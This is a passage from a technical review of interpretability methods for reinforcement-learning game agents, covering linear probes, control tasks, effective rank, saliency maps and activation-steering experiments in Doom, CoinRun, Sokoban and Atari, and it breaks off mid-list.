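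The comparison has two weaknesses. The compression ratio uses a uniform code as its baseline, so a probe can raise it just by learning how common each answer is. If the target is visible in a tenth of frames, a probe that ignores the activations and always predicts a 10% chance that the target is visible needs 0.47 bits per frame and reaches a compression of 2.1. Also, an agent that walks to its target will see it more or less often than one that wanders. If each agent's probe used frames from that agent's own play, part of the difference between agents could come from the frames. Using the same frames for all the agents would remove this second problem.

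The other weakness is that STRAT succeeded at tasks where PPO failed. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) reports that early results from its maze experiments were inconsistent until the agents were trained properly, and it warns against analysing agents that perform badly. STRAT may have succeeded because it had a better representation, or its success may have given it more varied experience from which to build one. Probing the easy tasks, where both agents succeed, would help to distinguish these explanations. So would the variant without position labels. It played poorly on the first ablation task, yet target visibility became steadily easier to decode from it, which suggests that a feature can be decodable even when the agent does not succeed.

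### The rank of a representation

Nasir and colleagues also measured how many independent directions the activations use. An agent might have 144 units that all rise and fall together, in which case they carry no more information than one. Effective rank expresses this as a number. Collect the activations for many frames in a matrix, find its singular values σ_i (the strength of the variation along each independent direction), and divide each by their sum to get shares p_i. Then

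effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i·log p_i)

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has a 97% share and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is 1.18.

STRAT's effective rank stayed high during training and differed greatly from PPO's. The number of singular values needed to cover 99% of their total followed the same pattern. These results fit the earlier theoretical argument that features may fade when reward is rare and that an auxiliary target can maintain them. The Doom label would probably have had a weaker effect, because a single yes/no label can support fewer directions than a description with 24 changing parts.

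Random features can also have a high rank, so a high rank does not make a representation meaningful. Nasir and colleagues also note that these measures rise when an agent learns to complete its task, which again makes it hard to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of success.

### Where in the network the change occurs

STRAT receives each cell in its view as a code for the type and colour of the object there, rather than as pixels, so it never has to learn what a key or a ball looks like. Its few small convolutional layers combine these codes, and a transformer after them keeps information from earlier steps. If features become easier to decode from such an agent, the improvement may come entirely from better memory.

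Nasir and colleagues tested whether labels improve the encoding or only the memory by probing the network in two places: the encoding of the current view before it enters the memory, and the output shared by the policy and the auxiliary head. If labels improved the encoding, the first probe should show a difference between STRAT and PPO. If they improved only the memory, the difference should appear only in the second probe. The paper's discussion does not separate the two results, so it is unclear where the change occurs. The same probes could be very informative for a Doom agent, because its label describes a single frame and any improvement would most likely be in the convolutional layers.

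*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence that a label can create a signal in an agent's memory. Foraging agents had to find food and water and avoid predators in a world of 96 by 96 cells, of which they saw 9 by 11. An auxiliary head on the recurrent layer predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point. Linear decoders could recover the agent's past and future positions, up to 50 to 100 steps away. In agents trained without the position loss, decoding fell to chance.

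Reward alone had therefore not produced a position signal that a linear decoder could read. The paper's broader claim is that planning-like behaviour emerges in these agents without any special machinery, but the position code, at least, depended on training the network to report its position. The position label also improved performance in large arenas, though not in small ones. Agents trained without it still moved in much the same way, so they either had another way of navigating or represented position in a form that a linear decoder could not detect.

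### Traces of hidden cards

The labels so far describe the current state of the game, but in *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) used the outcome of a card game called Skyjo. Each player has a grid of twelve cards, many of them face down, and tries to finish with the lowest total. Haile started from MuZero, an agent that learns a model of a game and uses it to search ahead, and added one head to predict the winner and another to predict the order in which the players finish. Before making its predictions, SkyNet also adds information about whose point of view the network should take, a step called ego conditioning.

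Haile froze the networks and fitted linear regressions to 44,179 decisions from 150 games. Predictions were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The number of face-down cards was easy to decode from both agents, with an R² of 0.75 for the baseline and 0.85 for SkyNet after ego conditioning. Hidden values were much harder to decode. SkyNet scored 0.076 for the total of the player's own face-down cards and 0.168 for the opponent's, while the baseline did not get above zero on either.

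Haile credits the auxiliary heads with keeping these traces of hidden information, but probes of SkyNet's internal state before ego conditioning did not score above zero either, and the baseline has no ego conditioning. Which cards are "mine" and which are "my opponent's" depends on the player's point of view, so ego conditioning might help a probe even if the heads had no effect on what the network learned. Training an agent with the heads but without ego conditioning would settle this, and Haile leaves it for future work.

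Counting the face-down cards can also produce positive scores. The average card in the Skyjo deck is worth about 5 points, so the total of the face-down cards can be estimated from their number alone. That makes even the low scores hard to interpret. A probe on the baseline predicts the number of face-down cards fairly well and should be able to make the same estimate, yet it does worse than guessing the average total. The probes may have generalised poorly from some games to others. A regression on the public information alone would show how much of the 0.168, if any, reflects more than counting.

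SkyNet played worse than the baseline early in training but was clearly stronger by the end. It won 36% of 1,000 games against the baseline after 125 rounds of training, 42% after 250, 67% after 500 and 75% after 1,000. Haile suggests that the extra training losses compete with the main one while data are scarce, even though their weights started low and rose during training. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers a related explanation for slow starts: auxiliary tasks change the network's features quickly at first, and the policy has to keep adjusting to them. However, the robot-arm policies that Dong and colleagues trained with labels were ahead at every checkpoint, so an early deficit is not inevitable. Haile appears to have trained only one agent of each kind, so the large number of games gives a precise measure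 of the difference between those two agents but doesn't show how much it would vary across training runs.

### What a probe's accuracy is worth

The Doom agent's 90% detection accuracy came from a head trained together with the network, and there is no comparable figure for the agent trained without labels. A fair comparison would require discarding the head, freezing both networks and fitting new probes to each on the same frames.

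The probes should be simple, because a powerful one could learn to detect visible enemies itself. But *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that when a linear probe fails, it shows only that the fact is not linearly available at that layer. For example, Wang and colleagues found that features from one maze task helped a new agent learn other tasks when fed into a small nonlinear network, but never when fed into a linear one.

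Common answers can inflate a probe's score. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe counted as correct if the answer was among its ten best guesses. Probes for an object's colour scored at least 82% on all six language models tested, but there were only about eight colours, and probes trained on meaningless labels scored as well or better.

Such meaningless labels are known as a control task. Hewitt and Liang introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), where the probes predicted the grammatical category of words. For the control, each distinct word received a random category, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. They defined

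selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

One layer of the language model ELMo gave about the same accuracy as a random representation, but with much higher selectivity. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the layer had learned nothing useful about grammar. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and nonlinear probes low selectivity. Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as inconclusive, because the probe may have relied on the property itself or on something else.

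A control for Doom must account for where enemies appear. If players often meet in one courtyard and seldom in the corridors around it, a probe that recognises the courtyard from its walls will predict enemies fairly well without detecting any. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in language models, where the property of interest was more common at early positions in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffled the real labels among examples from the same position, which kept the frequency at each position but broke the link with individual examples. In Doom, a researcher could shuffle the enemy labels among frames from the same part of the map. A probe that recognised only places would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

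Selectivity can mislead when researchers use it to compare two networks, because accuracy on the control labels depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting*, a 2022 study of language models, found that this accuracy fell sharply when a random network replaced the trained one. A network that keeps its inputs more distinct makes random labels easier to memorise, so it may look less selective. It is safer to report both accuracies for each network than only the difference between them.

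Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a fact can be decoded. The policy may not use it, as in the toy example, where the value head gave it a weight of zero.

### Whether labels crowd out other information

Training an agent to predict a labelled feature could make that feature easier to decode but others harder. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes as unresolved whether training a vision network suppresses information the task does not need or leaves it unchanged. Similarly, a Doom agent that learns to detect enemies might lose information about health packs or retain it.

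The test would need little new equipment, since the modified Doom engine already supplied labels for health packs. A researcher could freeze an untrained network and agents trained with and without the enemy label, then fit a linear probe for health packs to each, using the same frames. If the probe scored lower on the labelled agent than on the unlabelled one, the label would have crowded out information about health packs. A score below the untrained network's would point to active suppression. If crowding out occurs, it should also get worse as the loss weight λ increases.

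Several studies have run parts of this test. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained agents with convolutional layers followed by an LSTM to find a goal in 3D mazes from pixels. Some agents also had to predict depth or recognise places they had already visited. The researchers then used a linear classifier to decode each agent's location in the maze, which was never a label. The table compares the plain LSTM agent with one that predicted depth from its LSTM.

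| Maze | Location accuracy, plain agent | Location accuracy, depth agent | Score, plain agent | Score, depth agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 88.6% | 95.4% | 110 | 122 |
| Large, fixed goal | 80.4% | 94.0% | 155 | 202 |
| Small, moving goal | 51.1% | 85.5% | 66 | 91 |
| Large, moving goal | 33.4% | 72.4% | 51 | 109 |
| I-shaped | 87.8% | 62.3% | 203 | 269 |

In four of the five mazes, location was easier to decode from the agent trained with the depth label. This agent also had a second LSTM layer and received its own velocity, last action and last reward as inputs. Velocity alone could help a network track its location, so the label may not have caused the gain.

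The I-shaped maze is the exception, because the agent with the label scored higher there even though its location was much harder to decode. Opposite arms of this maze look nearly identical and require the same sequence of turns. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that an agent with a symmetrical policy does not need to track exactly which arm it is in. In a related agent, which also had auxiliary labels, the LSTM's activity formed two main clusters for the four possible goal locations, while the plain agent's formed four. Information can evidently disappear because the agent has learned a policy that does not require it, so a drop in a probe's score is not always a sign of damage.

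Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, varied only the label loss. The network was a world model for the game Flappy Bird, trained to predict the next observation from distance measurements instead of pixels. It played no games and received no reward. Some runs added the label loss, which trained the network so that a linear head could predict the bird's height, vertical speed and angle from the LSTM. This also made other game features, which were not included in the loss, easier to decode. Without the label loss, a probe could decode those other features no better than from an untrained network.

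The main prediction also improved, and kept improving up to the highest label weight tested, 64. A network trained with labels did about as well as one twice its size trained without them. The labels helped the main prediction instead of crowding it out, but they were closely connected with everything the model had to predict, since the bird's height and speed determine how the pipes will appear to it a moment later. Whether an enemy is in view has no such connection with the location of a health pack.

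Yu and colleagues got a different result with images of objects. Their encoder learned to separate images by the number of objects in them, but a decoder trained alongside it could not recover the objects' shapes, colours or positions. When they replaced the reward target with 256 random combinations of the image's values, the decoder recovered the positions and some of the colour and shape. Feature prediction alone had made the encoder treat nearly all images alike, so the reward target had not removed the missing details. It had preserved only the information needed to predict the reward.

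A network can also learn little beyond one easy feature if that feature is enough to achieve a low loss. One of the label-free methods that Anand and colleagues tested learned to recognise which frames were close together in time. In Boxing, the clock on the screen is enough to do this. A probe decoded the clock with an F1 score of 0.79, but the boxers' coordinates with scores between 0.04 and 0.19. For a method that predicted pixels instead, the scores were 0.27 for the clock and between 0.42 and 0.54 for the coordinates. An enemy label could have a similar weakness if something easier to detect, such as the flash of a gun, usually accompanies an enemy.

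Training on reward can also make features narrow. Wang and colleagues trained DQN agents with convolutional layers to reach one goal in a maze, froze the layers, and trained a new value network on their features to reach each of 173 goals. With ordinary activation functions, features from agents trained on reward alone were worse, on average, than starting again from random weights. Some auxiliary tasks reversed this result, and learning to reach five other points in the maze helped most. Wang and colleagues tried eight auxiliary tasks, including predicting the agent's coordinates, the task most like predicting a game-state label, and found no general rule for which tasks worked.

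Many of the ordinary features worked well for goals near the original one but badly for distant ones. Increasing the layer from 32 to 640 units didn't change this pattern, but a sparse activation function, which leaves most units inactive at any moment, made nearly all the features reusable. In that maze, the form of the features mattered more than the number of units, so a wider layer might not keep a Doom agent from losing information either.

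## What saliency maps show about where agents look

A probe can show that a layer contains information about enemies, but not which pixels that information came from. A layer that predicts the enemy label might respond to the enemy's body, the flash of its gun or the courtyard where players usually meet. Lample and Chaplot seem to mean the enemy itself when they write that joint training lets the filters "capture the relevant information about the game". If they are right, masking an enemy on the screen should change the decisions of an agent trained with labels more than those of an agent trained on reward alone. Saliency maps can test this prediction, but Lample and Chaplot published none, so the evidence has to come from other agents.

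### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make a saliency map by removing a little information from the image and measuring how much the network's output changes. They start with a frame I and a blurred copy of it, A. A mask M is close to 1 at a chosen point (i, j) and falls off around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of five pixels. Mixing the two images gives a frame with a blur only around that point:

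I′ = I·(1 − M) + A·M

They run the network on both versions and compare the scores u_a that it gives to each action a:

S(i, j) = ½·Σ_a [u_a(I) − u_a(I′)]²

They repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred images for an 80-by-80-pixel frame, and overlay the results on the frame as a heat map. A second map, made from the critic's value estimate instead of the action scores, often highlights different regions.

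An older method of making saliency maps takes the gradient of the agent's output with respect to each pixel. Greydanus and colleagues found these maps hard to read, because a gradient can point towards changes that would not appear in a real image. Blurring the ball in Pong has a clearer meaning, because it makes the ball's position less certain.

S can be large for a region that does not affect the agent's choice. Suppose a Doom agent scores shooting, turning left and turning right at 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, and blurring an enemy lowers the score for shooting to 0.7. S is 0.125, and the agent now turns left. If blurring a health pack lowers all three scores by 0.5, S is 0.375, but the agent still shoots. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) avoids this problem by comparing action probabilities, which stay the same when all the scores change by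 the same amount. Greydanus and colleagues used the raw scores because they gave sharper maps.

This method would be difficult to use on the Doom agent. A distant enemy is only about three pixels wide in the agent's input, so the mask would also blur the wall behind it. The agent also has an LSTM, and the method blurs only the current frame, so blurring an enemy may change little if the agent remembers it from a moment ago. Low saliency is therefore weak evidence that an object does not matter. Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent, which also had an LSTM, was sensitive to its own paddle but hardly at all to the approaching ball. They attribute this to the ball moving so predictably that the agent rarely needed to check it.

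### A hint planted at the top of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues also tested their method on agents they had given a shortcut. They encoded a strong agent's most likely action in a few "hint" pixels at the top of each frame, then trained a network to predict that agent's actions. A control network was trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself. After three million frames, all the networks scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell by watching them play which ones used the hints. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, and the hint pixels stood out for the networks that relied on them.

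The maps also helped non-experts judge agents. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents and asked which had the more robust strategy. From ordinary videos, 48% chose the agent that used the hint and 35% chose the control. With saliency maps, 26% chose the agent that used the hint and 58% chose the control.

This is good evidence for the method because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. But the hint was an easy case because it stayed in one place, far from any other useful object. An enemy detector that relied on the flash of a gun and one that relied on the enemy's body would have maps that highlight almost the same spot.

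### How training changes the map

Labels can change where an agent looks only if its saliency map depends on what it is trained to do, and there is good evidence that it does. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied the blurring method to PPO agents on six Atari games, with five random seeds for each setting. Maps from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.92. Scores can vary a lot between seeds, so saliency may be a steadier basis than scores for comparing two training methods.

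Guo and colleagues found that changing only the discount factor changed the saliency maps. In Breakout, an agent with γ = 0.9 was sensitive mainly to the ball, one with γ = 0.9999 to the number of lives left, and one with γ = 0.99 to both. A label loss could plausibly have a similar effect, but less directly. The discount factor changes the correct value of every action, whereas the label loss does not change those values and can influence the action scores only through the shared layers.

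Comparisons between agents trained with and without labels need care, because a labelled agent that plays better may have a more sensible-looking map for that reason alone. In the same study, Guo and colleagues measured how closely the maps matched where expert human players looked. The correlation was 0.17 for untrained networks and 0.32 for trained ones, so about half of the final agreement existed before training. During training, agreement with human gaze rose along with the score (the correlation between the two was 0.81).

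Looking in the right place also does not guarantee good play. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents' saliency maps resembled human gaze more than usual in the frames just before the agents lost a life. In one example, the agent was sensitive to an approaching ghost but still ran into it.

### Object detectors in CoinRun

In 2020, interpretability researchers studied an agent's layers in more detail using CoinRun, a platform game in which the player avoids buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. They trained a convolutional network with PPO for about two billion steps on randomly generated levels, with no labels. The only reward was for reaching the coin, so the network's value output roughly estimated its chance of success.

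The researchers did not trace this estimate back to pixels but to the activations of a hidden layer, the third of five convolutional layers. If a is the list of activations and F(a) the value that the rest of the network computes from them, the attribution to each activation is

attribution = a · ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

with the multiplication done separately for each activation. The integral averages the gradient while all the activations grow from zero to their actual levels. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), so each is one activation's share of the estimate. The researchers then combined channels with similar patterns of attribution into a few features. One responded to buzzsaws, another to coins and another to enemies moving left, and each was close to a single channel. Reward alone had thus produced localised object detectors.

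These features also helped explain mistakes. In one frame, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

To check their interpretation of the features, the researchers edited the next layer's weights so that it ignored one feature, and ran each version on 10,000 levels.

| Agent | Failures at buzzsaws | Failures at enemies moving left | Failures at enemies moving right |
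|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits mostly had the effects that the features' labels predicted. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed at them in 32.20% of levels. But removing the buzzsaw feature increased these failures only about two fifths as much as making buzzsaws invisible did, so the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis had missed.

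The researchers could find such features only in agents trained on many different levels. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops features a person can understand for aspects of the game that vary enough during training, and only for those. With few levels, a network can succeed by memorising details. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have used irrelevant background objects to memorise how many steps remained.

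The table gives averages over two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers judged eight features of each agent by whether each feature responded consistently to the same objects and affected the value estimate sensibly.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
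| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so training performance did not reveal these differences. The trend is strong, but the ratings are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven. They also list auxiliary prediction losses as a possible way to make agents more interpretable, but did not test any.

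### What a network can use to predict an enemy

A label specifies what the network must predict but not which pixels it should use. On a single Doom map, the surroundings may help predict whether an enemy is visible. Suppose half of all frames show a courtyard, where an enemy is visible 60% of the time, and half show corridors, where one is visible 10% of the time. A network that always answers "no enemy" is right in 65% of frames. A network that recognises only the courtyard's walls, and answers "enemy" whenever they appear, is right in 75%.

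The label loss would still push such a network to detect the enemies themselves, because a quarter of its predictions are wrong. But the network might also keep using the walls. When an enemy is a blur three pixels wide, recognising a courtyard where enemies are common improves the prediction. On another map with similar walls, the same association would cause mistakes.

Training on one map is still fairly diverse for enemies, which appear at many distances, angles and positions. The walls never change, so the network can memorise them. The diversity hypothesis therefore suggests that an agent trained there might have an interpretable enemy feature alongside features for its surroundings that make little sense to a person.

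For the full deathmatch, Lample and Chaplot used ten training maps with randomised textures, and report that the randomisation helped the agent generalise. Random textures stop the agent from using a particular wall pattern to predict enemies, although it can still use the shape of a room. The published comparison with and without labels used the limited deathmatch, which always had the same map and for which they mention no randomised textures. Such shortcuts were therefore easier to learn there than in the full deathmatch.

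*Unveiling the Key Features Influencing Game Agents with Different Levels of Robustness* (2024) compared the saliency maps of a specialised game agent with those of an agent trained to generalise. The generalised agent's maps concentrated on game objects, while the specialised agent's were spread across the screen. This is suggestive evidence at best for the link between varied training and cleaner maps, because the study compared only two agents and assessed their maps by eye.

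Another shortcut is to give the same answer every time. In *A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents* (2022), agents that had to find objects in simulated environments also predicted, at every step, which of a set of objects were visible. These labels are similar to the Doom label, but the agents did worse than those trained on reward alone. The paper suggests that most objects are out of view at any moment, so examples of "not visible" overwhelm the loss. A single label for all enemies probably suffers less from this imbalance, but the result shows that predicting a label that seems relevant can make an agent perform worse.

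### Building attention into the network

Some researchers add an attention module to the network so that it produces a map as it plays. The module gives each position in the image a weight and multiplies the features there by that weight, so positions with weights near zero contribute little to the decision.

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, added an attention module to a standard convolutional network. The modified network scored about as well as the original (624 points against 618 on Breakout), but its saliency maps were coarse. A second design produced much sharper maps but usually lower scores, which fell from 6,949 to 866 on BeamRider. The sharper maps did not consistently match human gaze more closely. On Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, their average value at the points where people looked was below the average for the whole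 image.

Convolution can also misplace the highlights on a saliency map. Neighbouring filter positions overlap, so one object may affect several positions in the next layer, and enlarging that layer's map to the size of the screen can shift the highlights away from the object. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) addresses this by starting with convolutions that do not overlap. In its main design, each attention weight corresponds to its own block of six by six pixels. Ordinary overlapping layers follow, because a network without them learned less well.

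They trained the design on 57 Atari games and found that its maps followed objects more accurately than those of an ordinary convolutional network with attention. The two performed similarly overall, with the design scoring higher on one of two averages and lower on the other. They judged the maps by eye, noting that no standard measure of interpretability exists. The maps show only where features pass through, and later layers may ignore a feature even if it has a high weight.

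The design of the network affects even saliency maps made by blurring parts of the image. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, an agent with attention was sensitive to points along the path it was about to take, while an agent without attention responded more to the area just in front of the player and to the score. A fair test of how training with labels changes these maps must therefore use the same network design with and without labels.

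Researchers can also train an agent directly on where to look. *ViSaRL* (2024) uses maps that people have drawn of the important parts of an image. A network learns to imitate a few of these drawings and then labels the remaining images automatically. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, need no human labels, because their auxiliary head predicts the agent's own saliency map. They also add a loss that compares the value of an action a in the full image s with its value when a mask M leaves only the most salient pixels:

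L_C = [Q(s, a) − Q(s·M, a)]²

This loss penalises the value estimate for depending on anything outside the mask, which the Doom label loss does not do. The method greatly improved generalisation in simulated control tasks with distracting changes to the image, which suggests that an auxiliary head can help an agent ignore irrelevant pixels. But Bertoin and colleagues combined the head with the masking loss, so the improvement may not be due to the head alone. The method also assumes that the agent's early saliency maps are already reasonably good. If those maps highlight a shortcut, training may reinforce it.

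### When the map suggests the wrong explanation

Even with an accurate saliency map, a person still has to work out why a region matters. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

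Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the game and checking whether the saliency map changed as expected. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, using versions of the Atari games that let them move objects and alter the score.

In Breakout, agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps highlight the gap. The agent's response depended on where the tunnel was, so it had not learned a general concept of a tunnel. If it had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the whole wall of bricks moved sideways. The highlight became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

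In Amidar, the score display was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by holding it constant or replacing it at random. Each change reduced the agent's reward, usually because the agent died sooner, so the agent did use the score, as its saliency suggested. But the score's saliency stayed almost the same throughout, and its changes correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27), so the map gave little indication of how the agent used the score.

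The third test is the most relevant to an enemy label. Enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, as they would if the agent had learned to avoid nearby threats. But over 1,000 frames, the correlation between saliency and distance ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies, and when the researchers repositioned the enemies, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. The apparent pattern was largely absent. Someone looking at a few frames from a labelled Doom agent could easily make the same mistake.

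The planted hint shows that saliency maps can reveal which pixels matter, but the Amidar results show that a claim about what those pixels mean to the agent needs a separate experiment. The tests covered only one kind of agent and two games, however, and it may be reasonable for an agent to respond differently to a tunnel in another place.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare saliency maps from the same agent trained with and without game-state labels. The claim that labels direct an agent's attention to enemies therefore rests on indirect evidence, mainly that agents trained with labels play better and predict the labels accurately, and that other training objectives affect saliency.

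Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) describe a suitable method for tracking saliency in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency of all the pixels belonging to each object, average the totals over a fixed set of images, and track these averages through training. Because the images stay the same, any change in the averages must come from the network's weights. They also compare agents under controlled conditions, repeat the analysis with other saliency methods, and relate the maps to behaviour.

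ViZDoom marks the pixels of each object, so a researcher could measure what share of an agent's saliency falls on enemies. If enemies cover 2% of the pixels and receive 20% of the saliency, their share of saliency is ten times their share of the image. An untrained network would provide a baseline, since enemies may stand out from the walls before any learning. Agents trained with and without feature labels would need the same architecture and several seeds each, and should be compared both at equal playing strength and at equal training time. Training some agents on one map and others on many maps with random textures would show whether labels can make up for a lack of diversity in the maps.

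The researcher could also use the engine to remove an enemy from a frame, or place one where enemies don't normally appear, while giving the LSTM the same preceding frames. An agent that relies on the courtyard walls should react little to either change.

The most important choice is which output to analyse. A map for the auxiliary head will probably highlight enemies, because the label loss trains it to detect them. The map for the action scores is a better test of whether enemies influence the agent's actions. If labels greatly increase the share of saliency on enemies in the auxiliary head's map but not in the action map, the agent has learned to detect enemies, but its actions don't depend on them any more than before.

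## Tests of whether the policy uses the labelled feature

Blurring an enemy on the screen alters everything the network computes from those pixels, so it cannot show which internal feature made the agent react. A probe can show that the network represents a feature, but not whether the agent's actions depend on it. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with a network that classifies faces as smiling or not. The experiment appends another attribute of the face to the network's internal representation and forces the output layer to ignore the addition. A probe can then read the attribute, but the network's classifications stay the same.

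Training a Doom agent with a label loss could produce the same result as in the toy example, and only intervening on the feature itself would reveal it.

### Adding and erasing a direction

A linear probe multiplies the activations g by a list of weights w and adds up the results. The weights therefore define a direction, the one in which the probe's "enemy" score rises fastest. A researcher can push the activations along it with a chosen strength α:

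g′ = g + α·w

The researcher can also erase the direction, which means giving every frame the average value along it. If u is w scaled to length 1 and μ is the average of the activations over many frames, then

g′ = g − u·[uᵀ(g − μ)]

Suppose that a layer has two activations, with values (3, 1) in this frame and (1, 1) on average, and that u is (0.6, 0.8). The frame lies 1.2 above the average along u, so erasure subtracts 1.2u and leaves (2.28, 0.04). The probe now gives this frame the same score as every other. Erasing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe can still predict the feature from the remaining activations. The researcher then erases that probe's direction too, and repeats this until new probes do no better than guessing.

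Any large enough change to a network's activations will affect its behaviour, so the edit needs a control, usually an edit along a random direction of the same length. When the edit erases a direction, the activations should also vary about as much along the random direction as along the real one, because erasing a direction with little variation changes almost nothing. The edit should also have the specific effect predicted. For example, adding the enemy direction should make a Doom agent fire more, not just play erratically. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies such edits to a robot policy and checks whether the response rises or falls steadily with the strength of the edit, and whether it exceeds the response to three random edits of the same size.

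The effect also depends on which output the researcher measures. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) examines a network with separate output heads for a neutrino's direction and for the uncertainty of that estimate. Some features were easy to decode, but removing or amplifying them did not change the predicted direction. A researcher testing a Doom agent therefore needs to check the action scores rather than the auxiliary head's prediction, as with saliency maps. The edit is simpler when the policy receives the predicted concepts as input, because a researcher can overwrite them directly, as in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

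### Steering a plan in Sokoban

The clearest interventions on a game-playing agent come from Sokoban, where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent with three recurrent convolutional layers. These work like an LSTM, but each layer's memory is a grid with 32 values for every square of the board. The agent learned from reward alone, and its input was a symbolic grid instead of pixels.

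Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts that an agent might use to plan. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either can also be "never". Linear probes that used only the network's 32 values for a square did far better than probes on the raw board. Adding the values for neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network stores each prediction at the square it concerns.

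For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. The solutions differed in the agent's path to the boxes in one set of levels, and in a box's route to its target in the other. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Each set had 200 levels, counting rotations and reflections. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

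| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses the concepts, because a success required a sequence of sensible moves. But the random vectors did surprisingly well. For the agent's path, the standard deviations across the five sets of random vectors were between 33 and 38 percentage points, so some sets must have worked quite often. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short path can divert the agent from it. The evidence is most convincing for boxes in the third layer, where random vectors hardly ever produced the long route.

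### From directions to channels and filters

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* studies a similar network, which receives the board as a colour image. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of its memory and classified 59 as path channels, which hold planned moves. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

One test of the classification deleted the information that a group of channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current image. This cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

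The researchers also edited channels to make the agent choose a different next move. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for a probe's directions. Editing the agent channels, which represent the agent's own movements, worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for a probe's directions. The paper attributes the probe's lower scores to its giving weight to any channel that helps it predict the move, including channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe direction that fails to change behaviour may therefore be a poor description of a feature that the agent does use. The score for the agent channels is low partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was pushing one.

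The paper then traces how the convolutional filters build the plan:

1. Filters that process the image activate path channels next to the boxes and targets.
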